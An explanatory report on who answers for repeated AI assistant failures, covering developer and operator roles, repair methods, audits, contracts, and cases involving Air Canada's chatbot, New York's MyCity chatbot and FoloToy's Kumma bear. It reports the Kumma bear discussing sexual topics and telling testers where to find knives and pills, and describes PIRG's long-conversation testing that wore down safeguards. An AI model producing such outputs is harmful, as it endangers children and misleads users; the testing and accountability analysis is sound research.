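# Accountability for repeated failures of AI assistants: who audits, who answers and who can put them right

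## Who builds, runs and checks an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are well-known examples. Many people also use assistants under other names, as the help window on an airline's website, the summary above search results or the voice inside a toy. Most assistants use a large language model, a statistical model that a company has trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of any text it receives.

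Some AI assistants keep making the same kind of mistake long after someone has complained. Responsibility for these repeated failures is hard to pin down because several organisations usually share the work. The *developer* trains the model and can change it. The *operator* runs the service through which people reach the assistant. One company may do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but often a shop, a bank or a city government pays for access to a developer's model and offers the assistant under its own name. An *auditor* is appointed to examine the assistant or its maker and has agreed access to inside information. *Outside testers*, such as journalists, researchers and campaign groups, are not appointed and have no special access, so they must work from what the assistant produces. The *affected person* is anyone harmed by an assistant's output or action, whether or not they use it.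 For example, a false accusation in a chatbot's answer harms the man it names even if he has never opened the chatbot.

Repair can mean *remediation*, which stops the failure from recurring, or *recourse*, which is what the affected person can obtain: an answer, a correction, a deletion, compensation or an order to stop. A company can provide one without the other. It may quietly fix the assistant and pay nobody, or settle with one complainant and leave the assistant unchanged.

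### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot answers that it is fine, but the combination can be risky and she should speak to a pharmacist first. The pharmacy is the chatbot's operator, and an AI company is its developer.

The error could have come from several places. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, a guide for companies that run language models, lists four layers of protection: the model, a safety system, the instructions and reference data, and the user's screen. The platform typically owns the model and the safety system, which serve many applications, while the pharmacy controls the other two layers.

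After the initial training on text, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to rank the instructions they receive. Users and "developers", OpenAI's term for firms that build services on its models, can override defaults such as tone and level of detail, but not the hard safety rules. Anthropic, which develops Claude, likewise distinguishes its own guidance from the wishes of operators and end users. The pharmacy can ask the model as many questions as it likes, but it cannot retrain the original. If the error about ibuprofen lies in the original model, the developer has to correct it.

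Filters check text entering and leaving the model. They typically look for hateful, violent or otherwise forbidden material, so a false statement about painkillers passes if it is worded calmly and politely.

The operator then adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, which accompany every question without the customer seeing them. The pharmacy may also attach reference material, such as its product leaflets. If a leaflet is out of date, the answer can be wrong however good the model is, and the developer has no way of knowing. Outsiders are in an even worse position. According to the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare, system prompts can change rapidly, and while Anthropic publishes those for Claude, other laboratories keep theirs private. A journalist who gets different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday cannot tell whether someone has rewritten an instruction or replaced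 the model.

The website adds warnings, links to sources and perhaps a button for reporting a bad answer. That button may be the customer's only way to reach the people who build, run or check the assistant.

Finally, nobody can reconstruct a failure later without logs, the stored records of questions and answers. When businesses connect to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and these may contain the questions and answers. Qualifying customers can opt for no retention, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required 30-day retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal. That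 system looks for patterns of misuse, so a wrong answer to an innocent question is unlikely to trigger it.

Some operators can consult their own records. OpenAI, for example, gives Enterprise and Edu customers access to logs from their ChatGPT workspaces. But developers do not automatically learn from failures. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on what businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in. This protects confidentiality, but it also means that the pharmacy's bad answer will not help improve the next model unless someone reports it.

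The customer saw the answer and had no reason to doubt it. A pharmacist would have spotted the error at once, but nobody showed her the answer. The developer may have held a copy for a month with no reason to look at it. One remedy is for developers to tell operators which uses they intended, and for operators to report refinements and actual effects back to developers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommends this in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

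### Five ways to stop a failure

The quickest remedy is a filter on the output. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises operators to block problematic prompts and responses as close to real time as possible, then investigate and implement a long-term solution. Even without access to the model, the pharmacy could replace every answer that mentions ibuprofen with a fixed message asking the customer to speak to a pharmacist. The filter would also block correct answers about ibuprofen and miss the same error about naproxen, a related painkiller.

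Changing an instruction takes little longer. The pharmacy can add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to approve a combination of medicines, or it can replace the outdated leaflet. If the leaflet caused the error, replacing it removes the cause. The added line is less dependable because a model usually, but not always, follows instructions. It can also cause other errors, such as refusals to answer harmless questions about cough sweets.

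Rollback means going back to an earlier version of the model, the instructions or the surrounding software. It suits failures that began with an update, and Microsoft tells operators to have a rollback plan ready. It does not fix an error that the earlier version also has, and it undoes whatever the update improved. The pharmacy can restore its own old instructions at any time, but it can return to an older model only while the developer still offers one.

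Retraining changes the model itself, so it can correct a failure in every service that adopts the new version, but not in those that stay on the old one. Some developers let operators "fine-tune" a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This can reduce a danger or, as NTIA noted, make it worse. Only the developer can fully retrain the model, and the process is slow and imprecise. OpenAI concedes that its training may lag behind its written rules and can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts them.

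Withdrawal takes the assistant, or one of its functions, out of use. It is the surest remedy and may be technically simple. It comes last because the operator loses the useful answers along with the harmful ones, and companies are slow to make that decision. A developer can also force the decision by cutting off an operator's access, as OpenAI did to the maker of the Kumma toy bear. None of these five measures helps people the assistant has already harmed.

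### Why the next wording gets through

A complaint usually concerns one answer to one question, and a repair aimed only at that answer often doesn't last. A language model computes each answer from all the text it receives, rather than looking it up in a list that an engineer could correct. A formal question about ibuprofen and a hurried one that gives only a brand name and "heart pills" can therefore get different answers. A filter for the word "ibuprofen" misses the brand name. Most services also add some randomness, so even the identical question may get a good answer in the test and a bad one the next day.

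Retraining meets the same difficulty. OpenAI writes that no training process can cover every situation that arises in use, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic had a similar problem with written rules. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reported that Claude had struggled to apply the company's guidelines to new situations, which was one reason Anthropic rewrote the document that sets out Claude's intended behaviour. Both accounts describe the difficulty without measuring how often a given fix fails.

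A fix therefore needs testing against many versions of the question. Microsoft recommends building varied test sets for each priority harm and repeating the measurement to catch relapses. For the same reason, a failure counts as *repeated* when the same kind of failure recurs after someone has told the developer or operator about it, even if the wording differs. An operator fixes very little by blocking each reported sentence and waiting for the next complaint.

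### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist. This definition is narrower and more useful than that of companies, which often use "accountable" to mean open or well-intentioned.

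Scholars disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought that explanation and debate were enough, but Bovens argued that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes accountability from a non-committal supply of information. He still preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

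By this standard, transparency is only a precondition for accountability. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, as a tool for transparency and accountability. Critics can use it to judge whether a strange answer is a mistake or company policy, and OpenAI has revised it in response to public comment. But a reader who finds a breach cannot make the company explain it. The Model Spec would serve accountability in Bovens's sense if a court or regulator with power over OpenAI judged the company against it.

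### Many hands, and many companies

Bovens's definition assumes that someone can identify the actor. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers make this difficult, a problem she called "many hands". When many people have contributed to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". She traced the problem through four levels. Companies make software without any one person deciding everything, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may be at fault instead of code. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the same four levels for machine learning. Trained models add to the problem, because a firm that builds on someone else's model takes over a component that is already the work of many people.

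Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability: treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. All three have modern forms. For example, a developer can present a wrong answer as statistically inevitable and nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues accept that some errors are inherent in the technique, but this leaves open who should bear the losses those errors cause.

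In 1996 the many people involved mostly worked for one organisation, or for a vendor who had assembled the parts. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that they are now spread across a chain of organisations, each of which keeps control of its own component and rents it to the next. Each organisation has an "accountability horizon", meaning that it knows the firms it deals with directly, perhaps those one step further on, and little beyond that. The developer does not know what the pharmacy's customers ask, and the pharmacy does not know how the developer tested the model. In many cases, therefore, nobody knows enough about both the testing and the use to assess the risk.

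The pharmacy also depends on its developer far more than the developer depends on any one pharmacy. According to Cobbe and colleagues, developers use this imbalance to write contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services at will.

Researchers disagree about how to divide accountability along such a chain. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, think it can be built up layer by layer, with each firm answering for its own contribution and certificates and contracts carrying the assurance downstream. Yet *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points to risks that arise only when components interact. In the pharmacy's case, the model may put the right warning at the end of its answer, and the website's sensible limit on length may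 then cut it off. Both components would pass their own inspection, so somebody has to answer for the combination. The operator is the obvious candidate because it alone put the parts together.

A business can also remain responsible for a service that customers no longer use directly. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the place where a person interacts with a service from the place where responsibility and evidence lie. If the customer's own AI agent consulted the pharmacy for her, she would never see the pharmacy's website, but the pharmacy might still be responsible for the advice. Their theory is illustrated with worked examples but has not yet been tested in the field.

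Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*. They conclude from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangements change. Their example is a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in which the person running it could not be identified. Accountability is easier for most commercial assistants because they have an identifiable developer and operator. The remaining problems are what each of them knows and what anyone can make them do.

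### Provider and deployer

Legal and technical texts use conflicting names for the same parties. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. Under these definitions, a developer such as OpenAI is the provider of a model. A pharmacy that licenses a finished chatbot is a deployer. If it instead commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own brand, it may also be the provider of that system, though not of the underlying model.

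| Source | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | developer |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | operator |
| NTIA | upstream developer | downstream deployer |
| Cobbe and colleagues | provider | customer |
| EU AI Act | provider (of the model) | deployer, sometimes also provider (of the system) |

A company's duties depend on its label. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because a customer that used an AI service for a new purpose would become responsible for training and testing it had never controlled. The final Act keeps a similar rule for high-risk systems. It also requires the original provider to cooperate and share necessary information, unless that provider had clearly ruled out a high-risk use.

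### Three kinds of audit

An audit can narrow the gap in knowledge between the people who build and run an AI assistant and the people who must judge it. How much it narrows that gap depends on who appoints the auditor.

In an internal audit, the company's own staff check the assistant. They can have the best access, including to training records and logs, and can raise a problem the day they find it. But they report to the managers whose decisions they are examining, and the company chooses what to publish.

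In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm. The firm has its own reputation to protect, but the contract sets what it may see and say, and the company can choose a more agreeable firm next time.

An independent audit requires an auditor whose appointment, pay and freedom to publish do not depend on the company's goodwill. Access is then the weak point, because it has to come from a law or from an agreement that the company cannot easily revoke. Real arrangements mix these features. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and to undergo and pay for yearly independent audits.

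Even a good audit soon goes out of date. Percy and d'Avila Garcez stress the gap between controlled pre-release tests and behaviour in real use, and call for continuous monitoring after release. They also note that earlier boards of outside observers could not change anything internally and took their concerns to the public instead. An auditor can establish that an assistant keeps failing, but someone else must usually have the power to order the repair.

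### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply whenever an assistant fails repeatedly:

1. **Who could detect the failure?** This depends on who saw the answers, who knew enough to recognise them as wrong, and who kept the records.
2. **Who could correct it?** The operator may control the instructions and the data while the fault lies in the developer's model.
3. **Who had to answer for it?** A voluntary statement does not count unless some forum could question the company and consequences could follow.
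4. **What could the affected person obtain?** A repaired assistant protects the next customer, while the person already harmed may need a correction, a deletion or money.

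## Air Canada and New York City: organisations that offer a chatbot to the public

Air Canada and the City of New York each put a chatbot on their website to explain their own rules, and both chatbots got some of those rules wrong. The public knew who ran each chatbot and where to complain. A tribunal awarded compensation to a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misled, but nobody checked whether the airline had corrected the chatbot. New York's chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists reported its errors, until a new mayor took it down to save money.

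### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page on which Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the journey.

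Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

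Moffatt then took the claim to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body. It decides certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a note by the law firm AHBL. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the written evidence, without a hearing.

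Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers called this position remarkable and paraphrased it as saying, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. The airline's attempt to blame the computer, one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, therefore failed.

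The claim rested on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses by doing so. Moffatt had not used the term, but Rivers found that the complaint amounted to it. He considered five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
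3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why the web page deserved more trust, or why customers should check one part of its site against another.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

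Air Canada supplied no evidence about how the chatbot had been built or tested, and Rivers found the airline negligent without it. Moffatt therefore did not have to trace the error to a model, an instruction or an outdated document. It also meant that any outside developer of the chatbot played no part in the case.

The airline's one potentially better defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms that govern its tickets. It did not submit the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the defence without considering what the tariff might have changed. An operator that has suitable terms and submits them could still try that argument.

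Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 within 14 days: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt may have received C$10 too little, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers calculated the damages from a total of C$1,630.36.

The tribunal did not order Air Canada to correct the chatbot or to find out whether it had misled other passengers. The tribunal can order a party to do something or to stop doing it where its statute permits, but Moffatt had asked for money. The only sign of remediation in the decision is the airline's remark that it had noted the issue. Another passenger given the same bad advice would have had to discover the error, keep evidence of it and bring a separate claim for a few hundred dollars.

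### New York's advice to businesses

New York launched its chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. Mayor Eric Adams's administration promised business owners easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (City of New York, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan*, 2023).

New York City's MyCity chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI platform, and a contractor called Nuvalence worked on it with the city's Department of Small Business Services. That department supported the content of the business website, while the Office of Technology and Innovation managed technology purchases. The office's head, Matthew Fraser, told the City Council that it had upgraded the system from version 3.5 of ChatGPT to version 4 in the summer of 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*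 (2024). OpenAI therefore appears to have been the developer, Microsoft the intermediary and the city the operator.

Two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published their investigation on 29 March 2024. They asked questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask and compared the answers with the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids this. It could not give the correct minimum wage, and it said landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The city banned such discrimination in 2008, with some exceptions, and Quartz pointed out that the correct rule was on the city's own website.

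Other people got different results. When Quartz repeated the voucher question, the chatbot answered it correctly. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a flat "no". The Markup then asked the same question twice, word for word, and got answers very different from the lawyer's. The city may have been changing the system at the time, or the differences may have been random. Either way, one correct answer was poor evidence that the chatbot had been fixed. The journalists had chosen their questions, so their tests could not show how often it was wrong.

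Adams said on 2 April that he had given the story to the team and told them to fix the problems, and that New York would have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared the errors to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that the city had replaced the page's warning about occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning described the chatbot as a beta product, still being tested, and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

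City officials already knew about Moffatt's case. At a panel that March, the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government."

### Twenty-two months

About six months after the launch, the magazine Entrepreneur tested the chatbot and still found several inaccuracies (*New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*). The upgrade followed that summer. The city also improved some answers and, The Markup observed, seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

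Fraser told the Council in September 2024 that the technology office collected data on the questions people asked the chatbot and the accuracy of its answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). Yet when Council member Erik Bottcher asked about accuracy a month later, the office's representative, Alex Foard, described improvements but could not say how much errors had fallen and needed to consult the team responsible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

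In March 2025 the city nevertheless extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general. Nine months later, the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) from the Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, found that the chatbot was still in beta and did not consistently give accurate answers. Adams had promised to fix it 21 months earlier, so this was a repeated failure.

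At a press conference on New York City's budget gap in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) put the reported cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000 and noted that the maintenance cost was unclear. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and written on the chatbot's page that the "beta test has ended".

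These sums are small beside the cost of MyCity as a whole. By October 2025 the city had spent more than $100 million on it, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 suppliers. Even the public bodies that oversaw the project had difficulty seeing who was doing what. At the September 2024 hearing, the technology office could not give the Council a detailed breakdown of the contracts, according to the New York City Council's *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024). New York Focus' *How Eric Adams’s MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) reports that some suppliers also brought in partner firms that city regulators never examined.

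### Who could order a repair, and what a business could claim

At any time during those 22 months, the mayor and the technology office could have switched the chatbot off or replaced its answers about tips and vouchers with a link to the law. OpenAI and Microsoft could improve the technology, but they did not decide whether New York should use it to explain labour law.

In Bovens's terms, the city had to answer to two forums. The Council could question officials in public and, in principle, pass a law or cut the funding. The Comptroller could examine the project from inside and recommend changes. Neither forced a repair, and the technology office disagreed with all seven of the Comptroller's recommendations. The journalists had no authority, but their work had the clearest effect. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen their reporting and suggested to him that cutting the chatbot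 could save money.

Responsibility for compensation is harder to trace. Suppose a restaurant owner read the chatbot's answer and kept part of her waiters' tips. The waiters could demand the money from her, and bad advice from a city website would probably not excuse her. If she sued the city, the reasoning in Moffatt's case would help her up to a point. The city was responsible for its own website, and its promise of "trusted information" gave her a reason to rely on the chatbot.

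A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind a New York court, and Air Canada's duty of care came from selling a service to a customer. New York's courts generally require anyone who sues a city over a governmental function to show that the city owed them a special duty, beyond its duty to the public. From April 2024 the city could also point to its warning against using the chatbot's answers as legal advice. The tips never belonged to the employer, so repaying them is not much of a loss. At best she had an uncertain claim for penalties and legal costs.

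The people most at risk from the chatbot's advice may never have used it. A waiter whose employer took his tips, or a tenant whom a landlord rejected because of her voucher, had a claim against the employer or landlord but was unlikely to learn that a city chatbot had recommended the offence.

### What developers promise operators

An operator that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may try to recover the money from the developer, and its chances depend largely on the contract. The contracts described here are the standard terms that a business accepts when it buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, though large customers may negotiate better ones. These terms probably did not apply to either chatbot, because New York used Microsoft's platform and Air Canada never disclosed its supplier, if it had one.

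Neither developer guarantees correct answers. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service* and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, but it does not guarantee that content will be accurate or "that defects will be corrected". An operator therefore has no contractual right to a better model, even if it reports the same failure repeatedly.

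The operator has to check the chatbot's outputs. Anthropic's business customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. They must also warn their own users to verify factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for the use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that customers who use them in medicine must comply with the law.

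These duties do not fit well with Moffatt's case, in which Rivers saw no reason why a customer should double-check the airline's information. Nothing in his decision suggests that Air Canada had warned Moffatt that the chatbot might be wrong, so the case does not settle how far a clear warning would protect an operator. A warning should protect an operator less if the chatbot contradicts it, as New York's chatbot did.

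Both developers also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap most other liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, lists the same cap in the version of the *OpenAI Business Terms* dated January 2026, which was still online in October. Some of OpenAI's other contracts are stricter. The *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for example, cap its total liability at $1,000.

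Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property. This means they promise to cover a customer's costs if, for example, a novelist alleges that an output copies her book. They offer no such protection when a passenger complains about false advice.

OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against claims related to their own applications and to the content that goes in or comes out. Anthropic's corresponding clause is narrower, covering claims related to the data that customers supply, their users' questions and breaches of certain rules. Since every answer responds to a question, lawyers could dispute whether the clause also covers claims about answers.

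Disputes under Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts go to arbitration, a private procedure with a binding result. The parties must first try to settle informally, for 45 days with Anthropic and 60 with OpenAI. Both contracts rule out class actions, in which many claimants sue together. Arbitration is usually less visible than a public tribunal, so one operator may learn little from another's dispute about the same fault.

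Once a year, business customers can ask OpenAI for an independent auditor's reports on the company's security policies, procedures and controls. Those reports could reassure an airline that passenger data is safe, but they do not cover whether the model describes refund rules correctly.

An operator's main leverage over a developer is its ability to end the contract. Anthropic's customers can do so at any time, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Either developer can suspend a customer that breaks its rules. These terms confirm the imbalance that Cobbe and colleagues described.

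### What consumers accept

People who use a developer's own assistant accept a different contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), they rely on ChatGPT's outputs at their "sole risk". They must check outputs for accuracy and must not use an output about a person to make decisions on matters such as that person's credit, job or housing. The terms limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous 12 months. Claims go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account, but users can always take an individual claim to a small-claims court. A user could therefore still bring a claim in a similar way to Moffatt, but the liability limit would keep any award low.

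OpenAI requires an indemnity under these terms only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic also requires one from consumers who breach its terms, according to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas.

Consumers are taking on more responsibility as assistants begin to act for them. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that can send messages and buy things, and users are responsible for what these agents do for them. Users must supervise the agents and raise any mistaken purchase with the bank or payment provider.

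All these limits apply only as far as the law allows, and some countries and US states restrict them. OpenAI has separate consumer terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

### How one loss passes down the chain

Suppose an airline pays a developer $2,000 a month for the model behind its chatbot. The model misstates a refund rule to 400 passengers, and each of them loses $650, or $260,000 in all. Most do not claim, because they never discover the error, have no screenshot or decide a claim is not worth the trouble. Forty passengers claim and win on the reasoning in Moffatt's case. The airline pays them $26,000, and the other 360 bear the remaining $234,000.

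The airline now asks the developer for its $26,000 back. The developer never guaranteed accuracy, and its indemnity covers only intellectual property, so the airline would have to prove some other breach of contract. The developer could also argue that compensation to passengers is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Even if the airline won on both points, it could recover at most $24,000, the fees it paid the developer over the past year.

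| Who bears the loss | 40 passengers claim | All 400 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | $234,000 | $0 |
| Airline, if the developer owes nothing | $26,000 | $260,000 |
| Airline, if it recovers the maximum | $2,000 | $236,000 |
| Developer, at most | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The developer's share does not grow with the number of people harmed, while the airline's grows only with the number who claim. If few people claim, it may be cheaper for the airline to pay them than to check every answer its chatbot gives. An order to identify and repay all 400 would change that calculation, but the tribunal in Moffatt's case made no such order.

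The passengers might instead sue the developer. They never signed its contract with the airline, so the cap and the arbitration clause would not normally bind them. But they would need a legal basis, such as negligence or a product liability statute. If the developer were OpenAI, the airline would then have to cover OpenAI's damages and lawyers' fees, and the cap does not apply to that obligation. The airline could therefore lose more than if the passengers had sued it directly.

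A passenger who had asked ChatGPT the same question would have no airline to claim from. If OpenAI were liable at all, its terms would limit compensation to $240 of the $650 for a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year, and to $100 for someone with a free account.

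## The Kumma toy bear: a developer cuts off an operator

In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, from using its models. A day earlier, a consumer group had reported that FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, talked about sex and told researchers where to find knives. FoloToy, the bear's operator, took it off sale and brought it back within two weeks. Later tests suggest that FoloToy fixed the bear, but the company has published only three general points about what it did.

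### How the researchers tested the bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has reported on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its researchers bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The others were Kumma, a small wheeled robot called Miko 3, and a stuffed rocket called Grok, which is unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot. Kumma cost $99, and its maker, FoloToy, gave no age range for it. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model through FoloToy's web page.

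The researchers asked each toy where to find things such as knives, matches and pills. They also raised sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Long conversations mattered because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as an exchange goes on. The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers presented their transcripts as a sample. They did not calculate a failure rate.

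In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid answering questions about sex and drugs. But Kumma suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, also suggested where to find matches and plastic bags.

Kumma stood out in the long conversations. After some talk about the cartoon character Peppa Pig, a researcher mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it described sexual positions and, unprompted, brought up role play between teachers and students. The researchers conceded that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Their transcripts show that the bear could produce this material, but they are not evidence that any child heard it.

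Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only when it ran on a model from another developer, Mistral, so OpenAI had no control over that answer.

### Off sale for less than two weeks

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe". It said it also gave them some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG could not find out whether toymakers had to use the tools.

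PIRG published its findings on 13 November. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. On 14 November, OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies". Futurism reported that the company then confirmed it had stopped selling all its products. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* suggested that FoloToy might have halted sales partly because it had lost access to OpenAI's models, as well as out of caution.

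FoloToy's marketing director, Hugo Wu, announced an internal audit of the model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. On 24 November the company began restoring sales after what it called "a full week" of review and testing. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* that a week seemed "on the short side", but that the real question was whether the toys now performed better.

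She could not have found an answer in FoloToy's published statement. It lists three steps: starting the audit, strengthening content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and deploying "enhanced safety rules" through the company's cloud system. It includes no test results and does not name the model.

Journalists who tried to identify that model came to different conclusions. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's web portal now offered GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quoted a claim on the company's website that its toys were "powered by GPT-4o", the model behind the worst answers. The news agency AFP found a statement on the website that Kumma used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. More than one of these accounts may be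 right, because owners could choose between models and a web page can be out of date. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether the suspension was over.

### The same tests a year later

PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025. The bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, including Kumma. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. These results are much better evidence of a repair than FoloToy's statement, because they come from the group that found the fault and cover the long conversations in which Kumma had done worst.

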